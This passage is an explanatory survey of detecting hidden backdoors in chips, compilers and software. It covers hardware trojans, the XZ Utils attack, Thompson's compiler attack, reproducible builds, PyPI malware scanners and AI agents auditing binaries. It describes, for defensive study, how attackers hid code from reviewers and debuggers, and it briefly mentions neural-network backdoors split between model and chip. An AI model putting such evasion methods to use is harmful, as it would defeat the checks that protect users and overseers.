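On a processor called Marocchino, which runs the same instructions but schedules them differently, 359 programs caused 253 of the 304 rare events (83%), defined as those that occurred at most 5% of the time in ordinary programs. On PicoRV32, which uses a different instruction set, translated programs caused 86 of 101 (85%). The team also tried triggers that need several events in sequence. On Marocchino, coverage of these triggers ranged from about 60% in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100% in the parts that decode instructions and do arithmetic.

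Similar processors evidently share many rare events, so a buyer can learn something about a closed design from an open one. But the percentages measure how many rare events the programs caused, not how many trojans they caught. Hasan and colleagues planted no payloads, and a buyer would still have to notice that something had gone wrong. The team also put together the multi-step triggers themselves, rather than using an optimizer to find triggers that the programs would miss. Chips with features that the public design lacks would have rare events of their own, and the team expects lower coverage on those chips. An attacker has good reason to put a trigger in such a feature.

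### A trojan made of two cells

Counting rare signals assumes that a trigger is a combination of on and off values, but a trigger can also depend on how quickly something happens. Yang and colleagues demonstrated such a trojan, called A2, on manufactured chips in 2016. It adds only one logic gate and a capacitor, which stores electric charge.

Jain, Zhou and Guin describe in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* how a capacitor can trigger a trojan. Each time a nearby wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor and then slowly leaks away. In normal use the charge leaks faster than it builds up, but if the wire switches often enough in a short time, the voltage passes a threshold and the trojan fires. In the A2 trojan, an attacker's ordinary program can cause this and gain the privileges of the operating system.

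Power measurements and logic tests are both weak against A2. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) note in *T-TER* that power measurements reveal only large trojans, and A2 adds just two cells. Logic tests would have to switch the right wire rapidly to charge A2's capacitor, and a set of patterns that excites each signal 1,000 times may space those switches too far apart. An electron microscope might do better, since the four-chip inspection found every added cell.

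Trippel and colleagues propose surrounding each important wire on a chip with guard wires, so that an attacker cannot connect anything to the important wire without disturbing a guard wire and leaving evidence. They estimate an overhead of about 1% in simulated designs.

### Leaving an attacker no room

Chip layouts normally contain empty space because engineers need it to route the wiring. A defender could fill that space to leave no room for a trojan. Knechtel and colleagues organized a contest to test how well this works on a 7 nm design, using a realistic, freely available description of the manufacturing process.

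Four blue teams, with 23 designers between them, spent an estimated 3,240 hours protecting six circuits that perform encryption or related functions. A red team of three spent about 1,080 hours on attacks and wrote 36 trojans that leaked secrets, corrupted data or wasted power. The blue teams did not know which trojans to expect. The organizers banned filler and spare cells for both sides, because an attacker can remove them to make room for a trojan.

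The blue teams shrank the chips, inserted useful or harmless extra circuits and rearranged cells to break up the gaps. They counted a gap as exploitable if it had at least 20 adjacent free positions, a size based on one version of A2. The winning team packed a circuit from about half full to nearly 90% and removed every such gap. The red team's software still inserted a trojan by removing circuitry that the chip did not strictly need and then moving other cells aside.

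In its most aggressive setting, the red team's software inserted every trojan into every protected layout. Most of these layouts then broke manufacturing or timing rules, and a single broken manufacturing rule can make a chip impossible to produce. For the final layouts of the three best teams, there were 108 combinations of trojan and team, and only one of these insertions broke no rules during the contest. The red team later improved its software and raised that number to 18. The other 90 still broke manufacturing rules, though the winners' layouts had on average only about eight violations left to fix.

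Filling the space made insertion much harder but did not rule it out, and each automated attempt took only tens of minutes. But the organizers told the red team which parts of each circuit held secrets, information a real attacker would have to work out from the layout. The contest also measured only whether the red team could insert a trojan. Knechtel and colleagues acknowledge that tests after manufacture might expose some of the trojans, because the trojans connect directly to the parts that hold secrets.

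### Whether anyone has found a real one

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in the circuits of a chip in ordinary use. Krieg (2023) wrote in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* that no real incidents had been reported, and that research on the subject therefore rests on assumptions about what attackers would do.

Some real chips may contain backdoors. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in a military-grade chip. Gohil and colleagues cite the report as a discovery but put "backdoor" in quotation marks, and Knechtel and colleagues cite it only for potential vulnerabilities. The project *rosenbridge*, by the programmer xoreaxeaxeax, describes hardware backdoors in some x86 processors, the family used in most personal computers. Finding a hidden function does not establish who put it there or why, since a manufacturer might have built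 it for its own testing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* also touches on the disagreement over which known flaws count as backdoors.

People tamper with finished devices. Zetter (2026), in *Trezor Wallets Also Compromised with Implants*, reports that the hardware hacker Joe Grand found implants in two Trezor devices, which store cryptocurrency keys. Investigators had already found implants in devices from Trezor's competitor Ledger. Trezor said there was no evidence that its devices had been compromised. Adding an implant to a device is a different attack from changing a chip's circuit, and someone who opens the device may be able to see the implant.

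The first confirmed trojan may also be in a chip's design, where most of the tests above would miss it because, like the microscope inspections, they assume the design is correct. A researcher interviewed by Semiconductor Engineering expects attackers to start with the design stage, since it is much easier to slip a trojan into a purchased circuit block or a hardware description than into a factory's process.

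Without real cases, researchers have had to measure detection rates on planted examples, usually from TrustHUB, a public collection of 106 altered designs. Krieg examined 83 of them and found only three that worked as described, did harm, stayed hidden and survived translation into hardware. One altered encryption circuit came with five files that the original lacked and was missing one that the original had, so a customer could have spotted the change without reading any code.

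Krieg's test is strict, and a design that fails it may still be useful for some experiments. For example, extra files make no difference to a detector that examines only the gates. But Krieg also found that many of the harmful parts could not become hardware, so finding them doesn't show that a detector can find a trojan in a chip. Detectors also do worse on harder examples. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* reports that representative machine-learning detectors failed to find the trojans it generated in large circuits.

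The lack of confirmed cases says little about the base rate unless someone knows how many chips people have checked and how well. Suppose that inspectors test n unrelated chip designs with detection rate d and find no trojans. They can then be about 95% confident that the base rate is below

3 / (n · d).

If 1,000 designs all test clean, the limit is about 0.3% at the detection rate d of 93.1% that TARMAC's developers reported. At the 24.8% that Gohil and colleagues measured on optimized trojans, the limit is about 1.2%, or four times as high. Against attackers who use longer triggers, d could be close to zero, and inspectors could then conclude almost nothing from a clean result.

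## The XZ Utils backdoor and code that differs from its source

Researchers who study hardware trojans have had to make their own, but programmers can study a well-documented real backdoor. In February 2024 an attacker hid one in XZ Utils, a free data-compression package that many Linux systems include. A programmer found it about five weeks later while measuring something else. Much of the attacker's preparation was visible on public mailing lists and in the project's public records, so others could later trace it almost day by day.

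Free software programmers keep source code in a repository, a public record of the code and every change to it. Maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, publish each version as a release archive, a compressed bundle of source files. Distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which assemble Linux systems from thousands of packages, compile the archive and send the resulting executable to users. Someone who reads only the repository has to assume that the archive matches it and that the executable matches the archive.

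### Two years of helpful work

Russ Cox reconstructed the events in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Lasse Collin designed the XZ Utils file format with help from others between 2005 and 2008, and was still maintaining the package without pay in October 2021. That month someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, and more followed.

In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that the project was too slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. Dennis Ens then asked whether anyone still maintained one part of the project. Collin replied that his resources were too limited and that Tan might take on a bigger role. When the complaints continued, he explained that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens then urged him to hand over part of the project. By the end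 of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer. Many of the email addresses used to pressure Collin appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to give Tan more control.

Tan could change the repository directly by December 2022 and published a first release in March 2023, less than 17 months after the first patch. Two changes that summer helped prepare the attack. Someone called Hans Jansen contributed a feature that picks the fastest version of a calculation when a program starts, which later let the backdoor run at startup. Tan then asked Google's OSS-Fuzz, an automated service that looks for errors in free software, to leave the feature out of its tests. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), Google's software labeled the request as ready to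 accept because Tan was a listed maintainer of XZ.

Cox points out that either change could have been innocent, so an auditor who judged them separately would have had little reason to object. An earlier change, from November 2021, looks worse. Tan replaced a safe function in another project, libarchive, with a less safe one, and the maintainers accepted it. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether that change was related to the backdoor.

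### Half in the repository, half in the archive

On February 23, 2024, Tan added test files to the repository. Two of them contained disguised versions of the backdoor's machine code and part of the script for installing it. Testing a compression program requires sample files, including damaged ones. A note in the repository had long explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no better source code than the files themselves, so reviewers had nothing readable to check.

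The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. Its archive included an altered build script, one of the files that control how a computer compiles the program. When a distribution compiled the archive, the altered lines extracted the hidden code from the test files and combined it with the XZ library. The altered script was not in the repository, but this didn't look odd because maintainers routinely add build files that the repository lacks. The project's own statement, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), explains that the test files are harmless without the code that activated them, so the project left them in the repository's history.

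Tan had also signed the archive cryptographically, so a distribution that checked the signature would have confirmed only that a legitimate maintainer had made the archive.

The backdoor also avoided places where someone might study it. In the first public report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) found that the code installed itself only during builds of Debian or Red Hat-style packages for a common type of 64-bit processor. Freund thought this restriction was probably meant to hinder investigators. Once installed, the backdoor stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools or if someone started the affected program from an ordinary terminal.

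### What the attacker could have done

The target was sshd, the program that lets people log in to a Linux machine over a network. The original sshd does not use XZ. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs, and systemd's library loaded the XZ library. Someone who audited only sshd's original source code would have found nothing wrong.

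The trigger was a login attempt made with the attacker's private cryptographic key. Before the login was complete, the payload ran any command the attacker had included in the attempt, with full control of the machine. For anyone without the key, the probability p of triggering it by chance was practically zero, so no feasible number of test logins would have revealed the payload.

The last five weeks went as follows, according to Cox's timeline.

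| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 23–24 | Tan adds the test files and releases version 5.6.0 |
| February 26 | Debian adds the version to its development branch, "unstable" |
| February 29 | A programmer proposes that systemd's library stop loading XZ, which would have defeated the attack |
| March 4 | A memory-checking tool, Valgrind, starts reporting errors in the XZ library on Red Hat systems |
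| March 5 | Systemd's developers accept the proposal; version 5.6.0 reaches Debian's "testing" branch |
| March 8–9 | Tan publishes a misleading fix for the errors, then changes the hidden code and releases version 5.6.1 |
| March 25–28 | "Hans Jansen" and others press Debian to update, and Tan asks Ubuntu to do the same |
| March 28–29 | Andres Freund warns the distributions privately, then everyone |

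The proposal to change systemd may have made the attacker hurry, though that is speculation. The affected versions spread widely in a short time. CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*, an entry in an industry catalogue, lists Fedora, Debian, Kali Linux, openSUSE, Arch Linux and the Homebrew package manager among those that distributed them. Some recipients were not vulnerable, such as Arch users, because Arch does not modify sshd in the way the backdoor required.

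Most distributions that had adopted the affected versions had put them only in pre-release software. Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, concluded that the attack had affected very few systems and saw no evidence of further tampering, but still reinstalled its own machines that ran the affected versions. Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that the attacker had ever used the backdoor.

### Found by a side effect

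Freund develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft and does not consider himself a security researcher. He described the discovery in a short comment, *A backdoor in xz* (2024). He was running small speed tests and trying to minimize background activity on his computer. He noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. Using a profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, he traced the activity to the XZ library but could not identify the function responsible. He then remembered an odd Valgrind error in his automated tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He wrote that the discovery had taken "a lot of coincidences".

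In his public report, Freund timed a login attempt with a nonexistent username. It took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it, an increase of about 170%, far above the 10% threshold common in chip testing.

The slow step was a search through lists of function names in memory, which the backdoor needed to find the function it would replace. The search ran when sshd started, whether or not the attacker ever logged in, so Freund noticed the delay even though the trigger was almost impossible to hit by accident. Timing would not usually reveal a poisoned neural network, because it does the same amount of arithmetic as a clean network of the same design.

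Other people had seen side effects too. The backdoor caused Valgrind errors on Red Hat systems, but Tan, a trusted maintainer, gave a false explanation for them and then replaced the two test files, claiming to have regenerated them so that others could reproduce the files. Freund got further because he traced the odd behavior to the code that caused it.

Reviewers could have caught the attack earlier without running anything. Freund pointed out afterward that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new test files. On February 28, Tan also introduced a small typo that disabled a protective feature of the XZ command. The records list Collin as the committer of that change, and Cox thinks he probably missed the error. The most direct evidence was the altered script, which anyone could have found by comparing the archive with the repository. In a discussion at Debian (2024), a packager wrote that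 he usually made this comparison and had assumed that other packagers' tools did too.

Automated review might now do better. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini summarized the differences between compiled copies of versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 of the XZ library, then judged whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged them malicious from either model's summaries. GPT-5 mini did so from GPT-5's summaries but judged the changes harmless from its own. Both models may have read about this famous case during training, so the result is weak evidence that they could detect unknown backdoors. The test also required a clean earlier version for comparison.

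A detection rate can't be estimated from a single discovery, and finding backdoors through their side effects misses those without noticeable ones. Freund might have seen nothing unusual if the attacker had written a faster search. Lins and colleagues think security researchers must assume that similarly sophisticated attacks are under way elsewhere, including in commercial software whose source outsiders cannot read.

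### A backdoor that no source code contains

Reviewers could have read the altered lines in the XZ archive, but Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler backdoor that reviewers could not find by reading source code (*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, 1984).

A compiler is a program, and programmers often use an existing version to compile the next one. Thompson first showed that a compiler's executable can retain information that its source no longer contains. For example, to make a compiler recognize "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab, whose character number is 11, programmers can write 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new executable translates the symbol correctly, so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v" and compile again. The number is now only in the executable, and it will pass from each version to the next.

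Thompson used the same method to hide a backdoor. He added two rules to the compiler's source:

1. When compiling the Unix login program, insert code that also accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. When compiling the compiler, insert both of these rules.

The second rule relies on a self-reproducing program, one that can print a complete copy of its own text. After compiling the altered source once, the attacker installs the executable and restores the original source. The executable puts both rules into every new version of the compiler it builds, and every login program it compiles accepts the extra password. Auditors could read all the source code for both programs without finding either rule.

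Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force review whose reference he could not find. Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (ACSAC 2005), identifies it as Karger and Schell's 1974 review. Thompson also built the backdoor and later sent the code to Cox. Cox (2023), in *trusting trust code*, reports running the altered login program on a simulator he had written.

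According to a set of notes called *Trusting Trust*, Thompson actually used the backdoor inside Bell Labs, where he worked. Because of a bug, the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone noticed the growth, fixed the compiler and rebuilt it from lower-level code, which accidentally removed the backdoor. Wheeler writes that the owners of the affected system never detected the subversion. Both accounts could be right if the person who fixed the compiler never learned why it was growing.

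### Reproducible builds

Both cases relied on a gap between the code people read and the program they ran. One way to close part of the gap is to have several people compile the same source and compare the results. Ordinarily this fails, because a compiler may record the time, a folder name or other details that vary between computers. These harmless differences make it hard to tell whether one of the outputs also contains sabotage.

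*Collaborative Working Sessions*, notes from the Reproducible Builds project, defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy of the program. The distributor publishes the executable along with a record of the source, tools and settings. Other people rebuild the program from that record on their own machines and compare their copies with the distributor's. If an attacker has tampered with only the distributor's machine, the mismatch will reveal it.

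Like the microscope comparison, this check covers the whole product and doesn't depend on the trigger, and it isn't affected by blurred pictures or dust. But developers must first remove every harmless source of variation, or the real alarms will be lost among false positives. Cox's team had to eliminate ten such sources from the tools for the programming language Go, including the order in which the compiler processed some of its data. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Andrew Ayer has since independently checked more than 2,672 builds of those tools, and all of them matched.

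Whole distributions are adopting reproducible builds. In May 2026 Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages could no longer enter the testing branch unless others could reproduce them, and that existing packages could not become less reproducible. At about that time Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that 23,728 packages, more than 98% of the total, were reproducible. The remaining packages number fewer than 500, few enough for people to examine individually.

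Debian's rule would presumably still have let the XZ backdoor through. XZ builds reproducibly, and one of Tan's first patches had fixed an apparent problem with this, so everyone who compiled the malicious archive in the same way would have got the same malicious program. As Lins and colleagues point out, a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive.

The check therefore has to start from the repository, which was rarely possible in 2024. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 packages that popular server software on Debian depends on. Only ten came from archives generated automatically from the repository, and the team could not determine where the code for nine others came from. The rest used archives that maintainers had uploaded separately or distributed through other channels.

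Comparing every archive with its repository, file by file, would produce many false alarms. Malka (2025), a developer of the NixOS distribution, explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that maintainers often have good reasons to add files to an archive, such as ready-made manuals and build scripts. Malka suggests compiling the program once from the archive and once from the repository, then comparing the executables. Harmless additions should not change the executable, but the hidden code in XZ would change it.

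Comparing two builds can reveal a backdoor only if the program builds reproducibly and the backdoor installs itself under the test conditions. The XZ code installed itself only in Debian or Red Hat-style builds, so two ordinary NixOS builds would probably have matched. To detect it, the tester would have had to imitate one of the targeted systems.

Participants in Debian's 2024 mailing-list discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* disagreed about how much it would help to abandon these archives. Vincent Bernat argued that the attacker would simply have put the missing part in the repository. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from the repository, so someone might have noticed it there. The attacker kept that part out of the repository, which suggests they thought people were more likely to read it there. But Tan could accept changes without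 anyone else's approval, so putting the code in the repository would not have guaranteed a review.

Another defense is to restrict what each stage of a build can read. Compiling a program should not require its test files, and *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) argues that a build system enforcing this restriction would have stopped the XZ backdoor. An attacker who knew about the restriction would have to hide the code somewhere else.

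### Diverse double-compiling

Reproducible builds also do not prevent Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same compromised compiler, because everyone then produces the same compromised program. David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check the first. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* proves that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrates it in practice.

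Let A be the executable of the compiler under suspicion, s its published source, and T a second compiler that can translate the same language. Write C(s, X) for the executable that results from compiling s with X. In the simplest case A is supposed to have compiled itself, so the tester first confirms that C(s, A) is identical to A. The tester then compiles the source twice:

B₁ = C(s, T)

B₂ = C(s, B₁)

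Finally the tester compares B₂ with A, bit by bit.

B₁ will usually be very different from A, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same instructions. But if T has translated s faithfully, B₁ behaves as the source describes. Given the same source to compile, it should therefore produce exactly what an untampered A would, so B₂ will be identical to A if A is untampered.

If A contains Thompson's two rules, they are absent from s. T should not add them, so B₁ lacks them too and produces a clean B₂, which differs from A. Comparing B₂ with A exposes the backdoor even if nobody knows its trigger or what its payload does.

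If another compiler, the parent, produced A, the tester first compiles the parent's source with T, then uses the result to compile s. In either case, the tester needs the source code and a second compiler that can handle it. The parent must also be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Compilers usually are, apart from details such as timestamps.

The second compiler may be slow, run on a different type of processor or even contain a backdoor of its own, as long as that backdoor does not affect this test. An attacker must therefore subvert both compilers in compatible ways to pass the test. Wheeler stresses that the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack has taken place, or write a new one.

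The tester can also repeat the check with several compilers. For illustration, if three compilers each had an independent 1% chance of containing a matching backdoor, the chance that all three contained it would be one in a million. But using three may be no better than using one if they all descend from the same compromised executable.

Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted. If the assumptions hold, a match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. Wheeler gives the example of a Microsoft compiler that turned out in 2016 to be adding calls to the programs it compiled so that they sent usage data, which his method would not typically detect. Someone still has to read the source, and the XZ case shows how a patient attacker can get past reviewers.

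The method is harder to apply to hardware because chips have no simple equivalent of comparing two files bit by bit. Wheeler suggests that electron microscopes might help, but the look-alike cells on the 28 nm chip show that two different circuits can look the same. Chip designers may also lack the legal right to see inside circuit blocks they buy from other companies.

In machine learning, too, what people inspect can differ from what runs. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between a neural network and the chip that runs it, so the network behaved normally when tested on its own.

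## How often reviewers and scanners find malicious code

Public package registries, where programmers download code to use in their own programs, offer better statistics than the single case of XZ Utils. They receive thousands of uploads a week, and people regularly find malware among them. Python programmers mostly use the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can upload a package and others can install it almost at once.

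### Twenty malicious packages among 20,000

Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, interviewed two PyPI maintainers who had worked on its malware checks and an academic who studies malicious packages. Each week, PyPI then received about 20,000 new releases and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages, a known base rate of about one in 1,000. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at about a minute each, so confirming the 20 real cases would take all of that time.

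The researchers then tried three scanners on 168 known malicious packages and 986 random PyPI packages. The scanners search a package's code for suspicious patterns, such as a command that contacts another computer during installation, without running it. The researchers counted a package as flagged if it matched at least one pattern. They ran each scanner first on the installation script alone, where Python malware often sits, and then on every Python file in the package. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying the measured rates to a week with 20 malicious releases and 19,980 harmless ones.

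| Scanner and files read | Malicious packages flagged | Random packages flagged | Real alarms per week | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI's own checks, installation script | 58.9% | 14.9% | 12 | 3,000 |
| OSS Detect Backdoor, installation script | 50.6% | 33.1% | 10 | 6,600 |
| Bandit4Mal, installation script | 66.7% | 70.2% | 13 | 14,000 |
| PyPI's own checks, all files | 85.7% | 67.8% | 17 | 13,500 |
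| OSS Detect Backdoor, all files | 85.1% | 77.2% | 17 | 15,400 |
| Bandit4Mal, all files | 90.5% | 84.6% | 18 | 16,900 |

PyPI's own checks on installation scripts raised the fewest false alarms, but they would still flag about 250 harmless packages for every malicious one. Reviewing a week's alarms would take about 50 hours. The 250-to-1 estimate assumes that administrators removed all the malware, which is surely too optimistic, but even with ten times as much malware, only about 4% of the alarms would be real. PyPI introduced these checks in 2020, and its administrators disabled them two years later.

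Scanners found more malware when they read more code, but they also flagged more innocent code. Popular packages drew the most false alarms because they are large, averaging about 23 times as many lines as the malicious ones. When it read all files, OSS Detect Backdoor flagged a larger share of popular packages (96.6%) than of malicious ones (85.1%), and it raised 124,267 alerts about a single popular package. Vu and colleagues also tried flagging a package only after several alerts, but when the threshold was above four, the scanners missed much more of the malware and still raised many false alarms.

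The maintainers wanted a false positive rate of at most 0.001%, or about ten false alarms a year, and were willing to miss many attacks to get it. They believed a skilled attacker can always get past an automated check, and wanted one mainly to catch frequent, careless attacks. In practice they relied on outside researchers and security companies, who ran their own scanners, sorted through the false alarms and reported what was left. Each discovery brought these outsiders publicity, so they could tolerate a higher false positive rate than the volunteer maintainers could.

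Later scanners do much better. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a scan of all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI between December 21, 2024 and January 28, 2025. The scanner flagged 144 packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 (78%) were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test packages that used the same functions as malware to download files or start other programs, and six were pranks. About one harmless package in 2,000 raised a false alarm, still almost 50 times the maintainers' limit. But the scanner flagged only about 26 packages a week in total, which a few volunteers could review.

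The scan does not give a detection rate, because nobody reviewed the 64,204 packages that the scanner passed. Vu and colleagues could measure detection rates because they started from known malware. But those samples came from attacks that had already been caught, so they probably include too little well-hidden malware.

### How long a malicious package stays up

The same selection problem affects data on how long malware survives. Marc Ohm and colleagues' 2020 *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, one of the two collections from which Vu and colleagues took their malware, found that malicious packages had been available for an average of 209 days before anyone reported them publicly. The average excludes undiscovered packages because they have no end date. Popularity does not guarantee quick discovery. In 2018 a new maintainer took over event-stream, a JavaScript package with nearly two million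 downloads a week, and added code to steal from Bitcoin wallets. According to Vu and colleagues, the code went undiscovered for nearly two months.

Two attacks in late 2026 each lasted less than two hours. On October 21 an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs call many different language models. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's own account, traces the attack to a master key that the company accidentally published in May. The company removed the file containing the key but never revoked the key itself, which eventually gave the attacker access to several of the company's GitHub accounts.

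Releases normally needed approval from a special account locked to a device in the company's office. Earlier in the week, the company had relaxed that rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen access token and approved it with another, which worked because a two-person rule may in practice check only that two accounts agreed.

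The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff noticed it shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23. People and automated systems downloaded it about 49,000 times before the freeze, according to Martin (2026), *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying out stolen cloud accounts.

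On November 17 someone uploaded two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (McCarthy, Piper and Read, 2026) puts the first upload at 20:35 UTC and the second at about 21:08. Both were gone by about 21:30. The package gets about 41,000 downloads a week, so at the usual rate a couple of hundred people or machines would have downloaded it while the malicious versions were up. The attacker collected stolen passwords and keys through a free web service, which captured at most 50 transmissions.

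Comparing the first malicious version with the public source code would have exposed it without any analysis of what the malicious code did. The project's repository contained neither that code nor any record of the release. Microsoft normally publishes each version in two file formats, together with a matching core package, but this version came in one format with no new core package. In the second version, the attacker moved the malicious code to files with new names, so a search for only the old names would have missed it.

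Both attacks were easy to notice. The malware ran every time Python started on an infected machine, even when the program in use didn't need the package, so many people had a chance to see it. There would be hardly any chance to notice a backdoor that runs only for someone with the attacker's private key. The short lifetimes of these two packages are therefore poor evidence about how long a payload with a rare trigger would go undetected.

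Removing a package from PyPI doesn't necessarily remove it from mirrors, which are complete copies of the registry run by other organizations. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) recommends that mirror operators synchronize regularly and delete malicious packages promptly.

### What human reviewers miss

Administrators and security companies rely on people to make the final decision about an alarm. Controlled studies of how well people read code mostly concern accidental flaws, which nobody has tried to disguise.

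In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds. None of the reviewers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may therefore find more vulnerabilities partly because they are quicker to report anything suspicious.

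In a later online experiment, 146 developers reviewed code that failed to check its input properly. They found the flaw more easily when the code made a possible attack visible. Many who missed it found it once the researchers warned them it was there, but 60 still could not. Adding reviewers helps with flaws like this one, which some people do see. If each reviewer independently had a 41% chance of missing a flaw (60 out of 146), five reviewers would all miss it only about 1% of the time. Independence is doubtful for a backdoor, because an attacker can disguise it in a way that misleads everyone.

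Reviewers in such experiments may also be more alert than usual, and people who know they are in a security test probably find more than they would in their ordinary work. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers which problems they look for in code review, only 9 mentioned security, although 105 worked on software where it matters. When then asked about security directly, 111 said they always considered it.

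One way around this is to test reviewers without telling them, as Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota did in 2020. Using false names, they emailed a few patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each patch looked like a small improvement but was meant to complete a dangerous flaw, such as letting the kernel use memory it had already released. The researchers planned to reveal the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved the patch, so that it would never reach users. They concluded that a malicious contributor could get such flaws past review.

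Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without their consent and wasted their time when they were already overloaded. The university's ethics board had decided that the project was not human-subjects research. Many critics questioned that decision because the experiment tested how people would react to deception. In April 2021, after further patches from the university raised suspicion, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting its contributions. The researchers apologized and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted.

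The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board disputed the result, concluding in May 2021 that kernel developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch in the experiment. Either way, a handful of patches is too few to estimate a detection rate. The board's review of 435 earlier contributions from the university is more informative. The vast majority were sound, but 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, so at least 9% had passed review with unintentional mistakes. Some of the 435 came from experimental bug-finding tools, so the rate for ordinary contributions may be lower.

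An experimenter can avoid much of the ethical problem by getting permission from a project's leaders without telling the reviewers. The reviewers would still be unwitting subjects, though, and on a small project the leader and the reviewer are often the same person.

### AI agents that search compiled programs

AI agents can read far more code than volunteers have time for. In February 2026, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues reported on a benchmark called BinaryAudit in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. They planted backdoors in open-source network programs, including lighttpd, a web server, and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to the computers on a network. They compiled the programs and gave AI agents the executables without the source code, along with free tools for making machine instructions more readable. In most tasks, the agent had to give the exact location of the function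 containing the backdoor.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 37%. The team made little effort to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled human could find them fairly easily. It also left out Go programs, which the free tools could not handle. On clean programs, the models reported a nonexistent backdoor or other problem 28% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, described a backdoor in how one server read its settings, but the code it described did not exist.

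In one successful search, Claude Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor in lighttpd that ran any command contained in a hidden part of a web request. The model first searched the program for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the system functions each component used and noticed that one component could start other programs. It traced that ability to a function whose name, li_check_debug_header, was still in the file, and read it to confirm what it did.

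Claude Opus 4.6 missed an even plainer backdoor in dnsmasq, seven lines of code that ran commands sent over the network. The model found the right function and saw it launch a command, but concluded that this was probably a normal feature of dnsmasq, which does run scripts, and moved on without checking where the command came from. Searching more of the code would not have helped, since the model had already examined the right function.

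Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* tracks later results on the same benchmark and lists two models with the best combinations of detection and false positive rates. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false positives, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a false positive rate of 17%. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, about one in 350 of Gemini's positives would be real.

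GPT-5.2-Codex looks far better, with no false alarms, but it was tested on few clean programs, since the whole benchmark has 33 tasks. Grabowski and colleagues also consider a false alarm rate below 0.001% necessary in practice. To be about 95% confident of a rate that low, an auditor would need about 300,000 trials without a false alarm.

These figures are for models released by early 2026, and newer ones probably do better. The top score on the benchmark rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026.

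AI has a stronger record with accidental flaws. Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, assessed 1,752 that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. These are percentages of reported flaws, while the 28% in BinaryAudit is the percentage of clean programs that were wrongly flagged, so the results are not directly comparable.

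Accidental flaws are far more common than backdoors, and recognizing a backdoor may require a judgment about intent. A reviewer can often confirm an ordinary flaw by making the program crash, but a hidden command feature works as its author designed it, so someone has to decide whether it belongs there.

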